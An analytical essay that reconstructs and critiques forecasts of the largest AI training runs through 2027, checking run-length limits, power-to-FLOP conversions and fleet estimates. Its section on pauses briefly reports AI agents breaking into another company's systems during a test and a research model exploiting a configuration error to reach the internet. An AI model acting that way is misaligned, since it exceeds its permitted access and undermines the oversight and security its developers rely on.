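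This reply only partly succeeds. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the budget grows and new chips join the run, but the training method stays as it was at the start. With the 2022 rates, the limit in this case was 10.2 months, compared with 14.6 months for a constant budget. With the newer rates for algorithms and hardware, their equation gives 6.6 months, less than the 8.6 months Epoch AI reports. Most of the chips in such a run arrive late, so the early months contribute little compute but still commit the developer to an older method.

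The stronger reply is that developers can also change methods during a run. A reader's comment on the forum copy of *The longest training run* points out that developers save checkpoints anyway and can resume from them with an improved algorithm. Switching to better data or a new reinforcement-learning technique is relatively easy, but a new architecture usually means starting again. If developers can adopt half of the algorithmic progress made during a run, only the other half is a reason to delay starting, and the limit rises to 14.1 months. If they can adopt all of it, only hardware progress is a reason to delay, and the limit rises to 40 months, far longer than any run on record.

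Competition pushes developers toward shorter runs. In a later comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a member of Epoch AI wrote that developers mostly weigh a model's improvement during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it later. The model behind Epoch's nine-month limit leaves out this loss because it fixes the release date in advance. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Extending a run from 90 days to 8.6 months postpones the release by 5.6 months, which could be more than a developer's lead.

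According to the Epoch AI comment, a limit of about a year should still roughly hold as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. That seems reasonable for a run that sticks to one method. For a 2027 forecast, the disadvantage of releasing a model late is a better reason than the derivation to expect shorter runs.

### When does a run start and end?

These arguments are about a single continuous run, but developers now train models in several stages. Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3 were trained when pretraining used nearly all the compute, so it made little difference whether their reported training times included post-training. A reasoning model may go through months of reinforcement learning after pretraining.

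Suppose a developer pretrains a model for 90 days and then spends 172 days on reinforcement learning with the same chips. The run lasts 90 days if only pretraining counts and 262 days, or 8.6 months, if both stages do. Counting both stages makes the run 2.9 times as long but gives only 1.76 times as many total FLOP, assuming 35% MFU for pretraining and the 14% from the earlier hypothetical reinforcement-learning stage.

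The nine-month limit applies less clearly to the whole 262 days, because the developer can wait until pretraining ends to choose its reinforcement-learning method. It then commits to that method for 172 days at most.

Continued training makes the end of a run equally uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). If the second model is the first with further training, its full total includes all the compute used for the first, and its run began with the original pretraining. A total counted from the September model would include only the additional training. Both are legitimate, but adding the two models' full totals would count the shared compute twice.

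Elapsed time can also include gaps between training stages, when the developer uses the chips for something else. A model whose first and last training days are eleven months apart may therefore have been trained for less than eleven months.

### Pauses

Developers sometimes stop a run on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it tightened security. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August. If OpenAI had stopped it at the start of the two-week pause, the run lost at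 least 24 days.

OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

A run halted for both pauses, the first 14 days and the second 11, would have lost 25 days, or 28% of a 90-day schedule and 10% of an 8.6-month one. Its total FLOP would fall if OpenAI kept the original end date, but not if OpenAI extended the run to finish the planned training. Goodput figures such as Meta's 90% cover hardware failures and maintenance, so a forecaster who wants to allow for pauses like these has to deduct them separately. The chips may still have been in use during the pauses, since Fortune's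 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing while the largest runs remained on hold.

The new safeguards could add as much time as the pauses did. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If generating text takes up 70% of a reinforcement-learning stage, and the monitoring runs on the same chips, the stage takes about 14% longer. Over 172 days, that adds 24 days.

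In late November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January to improve security and alignment, and said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then, WPXI reported. As with a site that opens late, the run keeps its length but may end in a different year. An 11-month run that starts on 1 January 2027 would finish in early December. Another six-week delay would move the finish to January 2028, and a projection for 2027 would no longer include the run.

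## Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt run and national project: two conversions compared

Epoch AI published two capacity estimates in 2025 that are easy to compare because both assume 100 days of 8-bit training and state the power required. The first is about 5e28 FLOP from 10 gigawatts of facility power. The second is about 2e29 FLOP from 7.4 gigawatts, roughly five times as much compute per gigawatt. On a log scale, one questionable step in the second estimate accounts for more than half of that difference.

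### The ten-gigawatt run

Epoch AI's study of decentralized training asks whether a developer that can't find enough power in one place could spread a run over many sites. Its example is a ring of 23 data centers near gas power plants in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. The study needs a FLOP total to decide how large a model the sites would train, and therefore how much data they would have to exchange. The conversion from gigawatts goes as follows:

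- 132 kW per GB200 NVL72 rack × 1.10 for other IT equipment × a PUE of 1.35 = 196 kW
- 10 GW ÷ 196 kW = 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million B200 chips
- × 3.6e17 FLOP/s per rack at 8-bit precision = 1.84e22 FLOP/s
- × 30% MFU = 5.5e21 FLOP/s
- × 8,640,000 seconds (100 days) = 4.8e28 FLOP

Epoch AI rounds the result to 5e28. It then imagines a model that uses 4 trillion parameters for each token and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens also gives 4.8e28, but the match isn't independent confirmation, since Epoch AI chose the model to fit the cluster.

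The 100 days exclude communication time between sites. Each training step would take about five seconds, and Epoch AI designs the network so that combining the sites' results takes at most a quarter of a second. If this communication did not overlap with calculation at all, the run would take five days longer. A developer with a fixed 100-day deadline would instead lose about 5% of the FLOP.

Epoch AI describes pure pretraining as a worst-case test of the network, and expects that in practice much of the compute would go to generating synthetic data and to reinforcement learning. Those tasks would probably run at a lower MFU. Epoch AI also assumes 2025 chips, although a real cluster of this size would probably have better ones.

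The 30% MFU is harder to justify. Epoch AI bases it on earlier runs in its database, which range from 17% to 55%, and mentions an estimate of about 34% for GPT-4. But GPT-4 was trained on A100s, which have no 8-bit floating-point mode, so its MFU is weak evidence of utilization relative to an 8-bit peak. At the 17% of 8-bit peak that DeepSeek-V3 achieved, the ten-gigawatt run would come to 2.7e28 FLOP.

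### The national project

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimate how much compute the US government could gather if it pooled private AI hardware and spent as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at their peaks. They say they are neither recommending nor predicting such a project. Their main estimate is that it could carry out a training run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027.

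They reach it in two ways. One starts with spending of $244 billion a year for three years, of which 80% pays for hardware. A dollar initially buys 2.2e10 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and this improves by a factor of 1.3 a year:

- 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 years' worth of spending at first-year prices
- 0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2e10 FLOP/s per dollar = 1.71e22 FLOP/s
- × 2 for 8-bit precision = 3.43e22 FLOP/s
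- × 40% utilization = 1.37e22 FLOP/s
- × 8,640,000 seconds = 1.2e29 FLOP

The $244 billion is 0.8% of GDP, the share NASA received at the peak of Apollo. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4%, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy. With that budget, the same calculation gives only 5.9e28 FLOP.

The other way is to count the chips that American companies are likely to own anyway. Berg and Ho value the AI hardware already in the country at $99 billion after depreciation, and project another $230 billion a year from the growth of Nvidia's sales. They convert the total into 27 million H100e. This is roughly consistent with the prices in the spending calculation, at which the same money would buy about 23 million. With Epoch AI's standard value of 1.979e15 FLOP/s per H100e at 8-bit precision, the run comes to:

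- 27 million × 1.979e15 = 5.34e22 FLOP/s
- × 40% utilization = 2.14e22 FLOP/s
- × 8,640,000 seconds = 1.85e29 FLOP

Berg and Ho give "around 3e29" for this calculation, which doesn't follow from their stated inputs. Reaching it would require 65% utilization, 162 days or 44 million H100e. A mistake over precision doesn't explain the figure either, because the H100's 16-bit peak gives 9.2e28 and the doubled figure that Nvidia advertises for sparse calculations gives 3.7e29. The headline of 2e29 matches the reproduced calculation, but it is also close to the geometric mean of 1.2e29 and 3e29, so they may have averaged their two results.

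The discrepancy has little effect on their conclusion. They use the 3e29 figure to argue that by the end of 2027 a national project could reach a scale that an earlier Epoch AI study considered for 2030. If training compute grows fourfold each year, a factor of 1.6 equals about four months of growth.

The timing is also slightly optimistic. A 100-day run that ends on 31 December 2027 has to start on 22 September, before the last of that year's chips arrive. In the spending calculation, chips bought in the third year, 2027, supply 42% of the computing power. If the project bought them evenly through the year and added them to the run as they arrived, the run would lose about 6% of its total compute, and more if installation took months.

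Both studies assume the run uses all the hardware they count. The ten-gigawatt run uses a group of sites built for the purpose, while the national project uses most of the AI hardware in the United States and so depends on government action. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone, without extra power or faster construction, would multiply the compute available to the largest project by four or five.

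### Where the factor of five comes from

The table puts the two conversions side by side.

| | Ten-gigawatt run | National project |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 10 GW | 7.4 GW |
| Hardware | 9.3 million H100e | 27 million H100e |
| Facility power per H100e | 1,078 W | 274 W |
| 8-bit peak | 1.84e22 FLOP/s | 5.34e22 FLOP/s |
| MFU | 30% | 40% |
| Run length | 100 days | 100 days |
| Training compute | 4.8e28 FLOP | 1.85e29 FLOP |
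| Training compute per gigawatt | 4.8e27 FLOP | 2.5e28 FLOP |

The national project gets 5.2 times as much compute from each gigawatt, and the row to look at is the power per H100e. An H100 alone has a rated power of 700 watts, yet Berg and Ho allow 274 watts for the equivalent amount of computing, including the server and its cooling. They list their assumptions in a note: 10,200 watts for an eight-chip H100 server, a PUE of 1.1, a utilization of 0.4, and chips that become 40% more energy efficient each year. The steps appear to be:

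- 27 million ÷ 8 × 10,200 W = 34.4 GW
- × PUE of 1.1 = 37.9 GW
- × 0.4 utilization = 15.1 GW
- ÷ 2.05 for more efficient chips = 7.4 GW

The article doesn't state the 2.05, which is the average efficiency gain over the H100 needed to get 7.4 GW. It equals about two years of improvement at 40% a year. Without the utilization factor, the chips would have to be 5.1 times as efficient as an H100 on average, which would take nearly five years at that rate. It is therefore fairly clear that Berg and Ho multiplied power by 0.4.

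Four differences then account for the whole gap:

| Assumption | Ten-gigawatt run | National project | Ratio | Logarithm | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw as a fraction of rated power | 1 | 0.4 | 2.50 | 0.40 | 55% |
| PUE and other IT equipment | 1.35 × 1.10 | 1.1 | 1.35 | 0.13 | 18% |
| MFU | 30% | 40% | 1.33 | 0.12 | 17% |
| Rated server power per H100e | 726 W | 623 W | 1.16 | 0.07 | 9% |
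| Total | | | 5.24 | 0.72 | 100% |

The differences in chips and overheads are ordinary disagreements about inputs. Berg and Ho assume chips that need 14% less server power per H100e than a GB200, which seems a modest improvement for hardware bought through 2027. Their PUE of 1.1 is low for a capacity estimate, which needs a peak value. It equals the average that Alphabet reported for its data centers in 2023, according to Newkirk and colleagues. Berg and Ho also allow no power for IT equipment outside the servers.

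The 0.4 is a different kind of problem because Berg and Ho also use it as the utilization in their FLOP calculation, so it cancels out when compute is divided by power. Under this method, a cluster with 10% MFU would get as many FLOP from a gigawatt as one with 40%. The method gives the same compute per gigawatt as assuming that chips draw their full rated power and run at 100% MFU.

### Does power draw fall with MFU?

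Measurements show that a chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic draws much more than 40% of its maximum power, so multiplying power by MFU is incorrect.

The most direct evidence comes from Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on clusters of different sizes while giving each chip the same amount of work. As the clusters grew from 128 to 2,048 H100s, the chips spent more time waiting for data from each other, and throughput per chip fell by 37%. Average power per chip fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts. A drop proportional to throughput would have brought it to 413 watts.

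Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, ran almost 3,000 training tests on six types of GPU. They found that power rises roughly linearly with MFU, but from a baseline far above zero. An A100 averaged 307 watts at 28.1% MFU, processing 128 pieces of text at a time, and 189 watts at 0.4% MFU, processing one. On a line through those two points, halving MFU from 28% to 14% reduces power by only 20%. The tests used single GPUs and small models, so they leave out the communication between GPUs that lowers MFU in a large cluster. Fernandez and colleagues measured that case and found that power fell even less.

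| Test | Change in throughput or MFU | Change in power |
|---|---|---|
| H100, from 128 to 2,048 chips | −37% | −6% |
| A100, from 128 texts at a time to 1 | −99% | −38% |
| AMD MI210, from 128 texts at a time to 1 | −97% | −51% |

These figures cover only the GPUs, but measurements of whole H100 servers by Newkirk and colleagues lead to the same conclusion. An idle server drew 1.8 of its rated 10.2 kilowatts. Servers in a cluster of 64 averaged 7.67 kilowatts, or 75% of the rating, while training a model the size of GPT-3. The lowest average among the nine workloads was 4.6 kilowatts, for a small image classifier that kept its GPUs busy only 36% of the time, and this is still more than the 4.1 kilowatts that a factor of 0.4 implies.

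An operator can also reduce power deliberately. In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) limited the power of up to 32 Nvidia H200 chips during training. The chips mainly slowed their calculations, while their memory ran at normal speed. Every job lost a smaller percentage of its throughput than of its power. For a typical dense model, the percentage loss of power was 1.27 times the loss of throughput, so a 30% cut in GPU power would reduce throughput by about 24%. For the pretraining of mixture-of-experts models, the ratio was 1.43, so the same cut would reduce throughput by about 21%. The researchers work for Emerald AI, which has an interest in flexible power use, though their results don't make it look especially good.

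A developer with a fixed power supply could use this to install more chips than its site can run at full power. With 30% less power per chip, each gigawatt of GPU power would support 1.43 times as many chips, but deliver only about 1.09 times as much training with a dense model and 1.13 times with a mixture of experts. Both gains are far smaller than the 2.5-fold gain from Berg and Ho's factor.

Planning for somewhat less than rated power is still reasonable. Replacing the 0.4 with Newkirk and colleagues' 76% for demanding workloads would reduce the gap between the two studies from 5.2 to 2.8. A careful planner might allow for more than 76%, because servers in the same data briefly reached 86% of their rating and a site has to supply those peaks unless its operator limits them.

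### How much power the national project would need

Other estimates also suggest that 274 watts per H100e is too low. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page attributes about 40% of the power used in AI data centers to GPUs. At that share, 274 watts would leave about 110 watts for the chip itself, while a B200 is rated at 474 watts per H100e. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that facility power per H100e will fall from 1.3 kilowatts to 550 watts, which is still twice Berg and Ho's figure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading machine of 2030 will deliver 2e22 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision from 9 gigawatts. That is 445 watts per H100e, three years after the national project would have finished. Removing the factor of 0.4 raises Berg and Ho's figure to 685 watts, which is much more in line with these estimates.

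The total power requirement changes accordingly:

| Assumption | Power for 27 million H100e |
|---|---|
| Servers draw 40% of rated power, as Berg and Ho assume | 7.4 GW |
| Servers draw 76% of rated power | 14 GW |
| Servers draw full rated power | 18.5 GW |
| Full rated power, with the ten-gigawatt study's overheads | 25 GW |

Multiplying the rated power of 27 million H100s by Epoch AI's later factor of 2.5, then applying Berg and Ho's implied efficiency gain, gives 23 gigawatts. Epoch AI doesn't seem to have revised the 7.4-gigawatt figure. The article had no correction notice in August 2026, and there is no obvious published reply to its power calculation.

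The larger requirement undermines the article's argument that a single site could support the whole project. Berg and Ho note that the United States already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, which would cover 7.4 gigawatts but not 14. They also consider expanding planned sites in Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania, to the required size, which by their figures would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. At 18.5 gigawatts, the shares rise to about 10% and 29%. If the project were limited to 7.4 gigawatts, it could run 10.8 million H100e at full rated power, and its total would fall to 7.4e28 FLOP.

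The chip count doesn't depend on the power calculation, so 1.85e29 FLOP remains a possible capacity estimate if the project can find more power elsewhere. Berg and Ho treated a single site as the worst case for power, but the ten-gigawatt study concludes that distant sites could train one model together with little delay. It also cites an estimate that the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centers if they agreed to reduce their use for 22 hours a year. A 25-gigawatt project spread across the country would need about a third of that.

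### The missing goodput

Neither calculation deducts time lost to failures, though failures would be a serious problem on clusters this large. At Llama 3's rate of one interruption per 51,000 chip-hours, the ten-gigawatt run, with its 3.7 million chips, would be interrupted about every 50 seconds. If each failure stopped the whole run and a restart took two minutes, as in the fast-recovery example for smaller clusters, the run would make no progress. If the national project used B200s, it would have about 10.7 million chips and be interrupted every 17 seconds.

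Developers would have to keep most of the chips working while a few restarted. Suppose a failure in the ten-gigawatt run stopped only one of the 23 sites, which average 160,000 chips each. Each site would then stop about once every 19 minutes, and two-minute restarts would take up roughly 10% of its time. But the sites combine their results every five seconds, so the others would also need a way to continue without the stopped one. Otherwise all 23 would wait for each restart, and the whole run would again be interrupted every 50 seconds.

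## The AI 2027 compute forecast: a run sized from a company's whole fleet

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 assumes that one company pools most of its AI hardware, just as Berg and Ho's national project pools most of a country's. AI 2027 is a scenario about a fictional leading AI developer, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Dean estimates the training compute of five of the developer's models, Agent-0 to Agent-4. He estimates that Agent-2, which finishes training in March 2027, uses 2e28 FLOP, about 1,000 times as much as GPT-4.

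Dean doesn't start from an announced site. He starts from the world's chip production and narrows it down:

**training compute = world stock of H100e × company's share × share of the company's compute used for training × FLOP/s per H100e × utilization × training period**

### From chip factories to a world stock

Dean splits the growth of the world stock into better chips and more chips. He expected Nvidia's Rubin generation to have six times the H100's peak 16-bit performance on 2.4 times the silicon area. That is 2.5 times the performance per unit of area in three years, or growth of about 1.35 times a year.

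Dean considered three possible bottlenecks in chip production and identified two as limits: advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the memory itself. Silicon wafers were not a limit, because AI chips had used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023. Dean expected the raw output of packaging and memory to double each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. This gives growth of about 1.65 times a year in chip area, or about 2.25 times a year in H100e once improvements in chip performance are included.

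| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area produced (in H100-sized chips) | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chips produced (H100e) | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| World stock at year end (H100e) | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |

The third row is the product of the first two, rounded. The stock grows slightly more slowly than cumulative production because Dean assumes that chips stay in use for about four years.

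Dean's H100e is based on a chip's throughput multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so an H100 gets almost the same score at 8-bit and 16-bit precision. Epoch AI's 8-bit definition gives almost the same result for Nvidia's current chips. A B200 is worth 2.5 H100s by Dean's figures and 2.53 by Epoch AI's. Dean's FLOP totals are in 16-bit operations, at 1e15 FLOP/s per H100e. He notes that Agent-2's 2e28 FLOP would be 4e28 in 8-bit operations.

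### The company's share and the training share

Dean uses OpenAI as the example of a leading company. OpenAI reportedly expected to spend $5.4 billion on compute in 2024, and Dean infers from this that it rented 250,000 H100s on average, which works out to $2.47 per chip-hour. He estimates its fleet at 460,000 by the end of that year, about 5% of the world stock, and projects a share of up to 20% by the end of 2027.

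He then estimates that OpenAI used 40% of its 2024 compute for training runs, 33% for serving users, 20% for generating synthetic training data and only 4% for research experiments. In his projection, the training share stays near 40% through 2026 and falls to 20% by late 2027, as the company shifts its chips to AI systems that do research and to the experiments they need.

Dean labels his sections by how much evidence supports them. He calls the sections on chip production and the division of chips among companies "uncertain but informed". He calls the section on the division of compute within a company "exploratory and uncertain", a best guess rather than an informed forecast. The table of training runs is in a later section that he also labels informed, even though every row depends on the exploratory estimate of the share of compute used for training. In his introduction, he does caution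 that this later section depends far more on the rapid progress in the scenario.

### Reproducing the training runs

The calculation for Agent-2, which trains from April 2026 to March 2027, goes as follows:

- 38 million H100e in the world × 14% × 36% = 1.92 million H100e
- × 1e15 FLOP/s = 1.92e21 FLOP/s
- × 30% utilization = 5.7e20 FLOP/s
- × 28,944,000 seconds (335 days, or eleven months) = 1.7e28 FLOP

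Dean rounds this figure to 2e28. The table shows the same calculation for the other models, with each period counted from its first month to its last. It includes a 40% column because Dean gives two values for utilization.

| Model | Training period | H100e used for training | FLOP at 30% | FLOP at 40% | Dean's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10M × 6% × 40% = 240,000 | 1.3e27 | 1.8e27 | 1e27 |
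| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18M × 9% × 40% = 648,000 | 3.6e27 | 4.8e27 | 4e27 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38M × 14% × 36% = 1,915,000 | 1.7e28 | 2.2e28 | 2e28 |
| Agent-3 | Mar 2027 – Aug 2027 | 60M × 16% × 24% = 2,304,000 | 9.1e27 | 1.2e28 | +1e28 |
| Agent-4 | Aug 2027 – Dec 2027 | 80M × 18% × 20% = 2,880,000 | 9.1e27 | 1.2e28 | +1e28 |

The plus signs mark further training of an existing model. Dean expected no large pretraining runs in 2027, so Agent-3 and Agent-4 continue from Agent-2. Agent-4's total is 4e28 FLOP.

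Dean gives the 40% utilization with his chart of compute growth and the 30% in his table of the company's yearly compute budgets. Using 40% instead of 30% raises every total by a third, or 0.12 in base-10 logarithms. After rounding, this makes no difference to the last three models, but it would change the first two figures to 2e27 and 5e27. Dean therefore probably used about 30% for the training runs.

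A footnote gives a third set of values, 35% for pretraining and 20% for post-training. He thought pretraining took 60% of training compute in 2024, which gives an average of 29% and may be where the 30% comes from. But he expected post-training to take 60% in 2026 and 95% by late 2027, which lowers the average to 26% for Agent-2 and 21% for Agent-4. Agent-2's total would then fall to 1.4e28 and Agent-4's addition to about 6e27. Even 20% is optimistic for reinforcement learning, for which Denain and Wu assume 5–20%.

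The 38 million H100e in the Agent-2 row also looks high. If the stock grows smoothly between Dean's year-end figures, it averages about 33 million over the training period and doesn't reach 38 million until December 2026. Using the average instead would reduce the total by roughly another 13%.

Using the forecast for 2026 also requires allowing for the finishing date. If Agent-2's hardware grew at the same rate as the world stock, the model would have about three quarters of its compute by the end of 2026, or 1.3e28 FLOP at 30% utilization.

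### Why the total is larger than a single run

Each total covers all the compute the company uses for training during the period, including both pretraining and post-training, on whichever chips it has. The pretraining part of Agent-2 is about 8e27 FLOP, based on Dean's 2026 split and his 35% utilization for pretraining. The totals exclude synthetic data generation. Dean gives it half as much compute as training in 2026, so counting it as part of a run would add roughly 50% to the chip-time.

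His description of 2024 shows how much difference the pooling makes. The company's compute budget for the year was 2.5e27 FLOP, of which 40%, or 1e27, was for training. The largest pretraining run he thought OpenAI had done was about 3e26, on 100,000 H100s for four months. He adds 2.5 months of reinforcement learning on the same number of chips, which at 20% utilization is another 1.3e26. Together, the two runs used less than half of the training compute. The rest presumably went to other models, failed attempts and smaller runs.

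From Agent-0 onward, the table assigns the whole amount to a single model. If Agent-2 instead got the same fraction as the two pieces of work Dean describes for 2024, its total would be about 7e27 FLOP.

Dean attributed the 2024 limit to OpenAI renting from at least three providers, and to chips in different data centers probably not being connected well enough for a larger run. He expected companies to spread their largest runs over two or three data centers, which would be roughly enough for Agent-2. At his 2026 split, pretraining would occupy 766,000 H100e on average, and post-training would occupy the other 1.15 million. The Abilene site alone had 1.02 million H100e in November 2026, more than pretraining would need, and post-training is easier to spread across sites. The difficulty of connecting sites is therefore not a strong objection to a model trained mostly through post-training.

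Pooling compute over time is harder to defend. The forecast puts the world stock at about 22 million H100e at the start of April 2026. Applying the same 14% and 36% gives a run 1.1 million H100e at the start and over 2 million by the end. A run that stayed on its original chips for eleven months would reach 9.6e27 FLOP instead of 1.7e28. Developers can add chips as they arrive, especially for post-training, but the calculation also requires them to train nothing else during that time. A company that sells its models would have to stop updating its smaller ones and give up any experiment large enough to count as a training run.

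The 36% share is also far above the share that developers seem to have spent on training the models they release. Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Most of the compute Dean assigns to training that year seems to have been used for research.

### Checking the forecast's chip counts

Dean's forecast of the world's AI chip stock has been fairly accurate so far. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million H100e were operating if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Dean's figure of 18 million is between the sold and operating estimates.

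This accuracy is partly luck, because two errors roughly cancelled at the end of 2025. Dean's starting point of 8.5 million H100e was too high, since Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled in 2025 implies about 6.7 million at the start of that year. His growth rate was too low, since Epoch AI puts growth since 2022 at about 3.3 times a year. The errors won't keep cancelling if growth stays fast. Epoch AI expected the world's capacity to grow roughly two to three times in 2026. Starting from 16 million operating H100e, this gives 32 to 48 million at the end of 2026, with Dean's 40 million in the middle. Another tripling in 2027 would take the upper figure to 144 million, well above his 100 million.

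The table compares his company figures with Epoch AI's later estimates.

| Fleet | Dean's forecast (H100e) | Epoch AI's median (H100e) | Epoch AI's 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 460,000 | 384,000 | 276,000–485,000 |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 | 360,000 | 209,000 | 145,000–298,000 |
| OpenAI, average for Agent-1's period | 1,620,000 | about 1,300,000 | not given |
| xAI, end of 2025 | about 1,500,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

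The Agent-1 row assumes that OpenAI's fleet grew steadily in 2025 and at the same rate into 2026. Dean's estimate for OpenAI was somewhat high but within Epoch AI's uncertainty range. His estimate for Anthropic was well outside Epoch AI's range, and much of it came from a cluster of 400,000 Amazon-designed Trainium2 chips. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, those chips equal about 263,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's entire fleet, so Dean may have counted chips that weren't yet running.

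The xAI figure adds his projected 2025 purchases to a fleet of 200,000 and is 2.4 times too high. It relies on an announced plan to spend about $30 billion on servers that year. A forecast of world production can't go wrong in quite this way, because chips that one company doesn't buy usually go to another.

For Agent-2, the relevant fleet is the leading company's from April 2026 to March 2027. Dean's inputs put it at 5.3 million H100e (38 million × 14%). OpenAI's fleet would average about 5 million over the same eleven months if it kept quadrupling each year from the 1.74 million it had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers that growth plausible, partly because OpenAI's president said the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 is also close to the 10 gigawatts Dean projected for the leading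 company in December 2027.

Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's fleet was 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025 (range 842,000 to 1.72 million), about two thirds the size of OpenAI's. The central estimate relies on an OpenAI memo to investors, and OpenAI is not a neutral source on a competitor, but the known Amazon sites used by Anthropic are consistent with a fleet of that size. Some outside forecasts put each company at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If they are right, both companies will have about as much hardware as Dean expected the leader to have. He allowed for this by saying that his "leading AI company" could be any of the top one to three.

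All the 2026 comparisons are between projections, because Epoch AI's fleet estimates stop at the end of 2025. They still support the part of the forecast that Dean called informed. An error of 10% or 20% in OpenAI's fleet is small compared with the possible error in the training share, which could be five times too high.

### Later comments from the AI Futures Project

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, found that compute growth was mostly on pace in early 2026, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The group's best guess was that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5, though it was extremely uncertain. If that guess is right and GPT-4.5 took about 2e26 FLOP, the 4e27 that Dean projected for Agent-1 by February 2026 was about 20 times the largest run at the time. His estimate of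 OpenAI's fleet in that period was only about a quarter too high.

In the review, the group expects training compute to grow more slowly in later years, but it doesn't give new training totals to replace those in Dean's table.

Europe 2031, a separate scenario project that builds on Dean's work, gives some information about a revised world forecast. Its *Compute Forecast* reports that the AI Futures Project projected in 2025 that AI compute worldwide would reach 435 gigawatts by 2030, and that that group's forthcoming work projects slower growth. An earlier draft of the page gave the new figure as 300 gigawatts, 31% lower, but the current version omits it.

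This slowdown mostly comes after the period that matters for Agent-2. Europe 2031 puts current growth in gigawatts at about 2.2 times a year. Combined with the trend Dean cites of 1.26 times more computing per watt each year, that gives about 2.8 times a year in H100e, faster than his 2.25. Europe 2031 also puts the world's AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, twice Dean's figure for the end of 2025. Since his chip count was about right, he probably assumed too little power per chip, although the two estimates may not cover the same equipment. Using his power figures to convert announced gigawatts into chips would overestimate the number of chips.

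The 2027 rows are the most out of date. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives by the end of that year, and the training share falls to 20% because automated researchers need the chips. In *AI 2040*, a later AI Futures Project scenario about how governments could delay superintelligence, it arrives in 2030 if governments don't delay it. If automated research comes that late, the company has less reason to cut training in 2027. Keeping the share at 40% would double Agent-4's addition from 9e27 to 1.8e28 FLOP, if the company still put all its training compute into one model.

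## Stargate Abilene and Microsoft Fairwater: runs sized from a single site

Dean's forecast for AI 2027 starts from a company's whole fleet. Other forecasters start from one large site and assume a single run uses all of it. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, did this in 2025 for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. An Epoch AI measure of Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin leads to a similar estimate. Nesov was right about the number of chips at Abilene. The Wisconsin figure for the end of 2027 now looks more than five times too high, because most of the site will open later than Epoch AI expected.

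### Nesov's estimate for Abilene

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Nesov expected Abilene to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with a combined 16-bit peak of about 1.1e21 FLOP/s. He put the largest model they could pretrain at about 4e27 FLOP. He doesn't state a utilization or run length beside this figure, but a footnote to his estimate for the previous generation of models gives 40% and 3.5 months. The same values reproduce the Abilene total:

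- 450,000 chips × 2.5e15 FLOP/s = 1.13e21 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision
- × 40% utilization = 4.5e20 FLOP/s
- × 9,200,000 seconds (3.5 months) = 4.1e27 FLOP

The result is 3.7e27 FLOP with 400,000 chips and 4.6e27 with 500,000. The calculation has no separate term for goodput, so the 40% utilization must also account for failures. At 90% goodput, 40% overall would require an MFU of 44%, slightly more than Llama 3 405B achieved on 8,192 chips.

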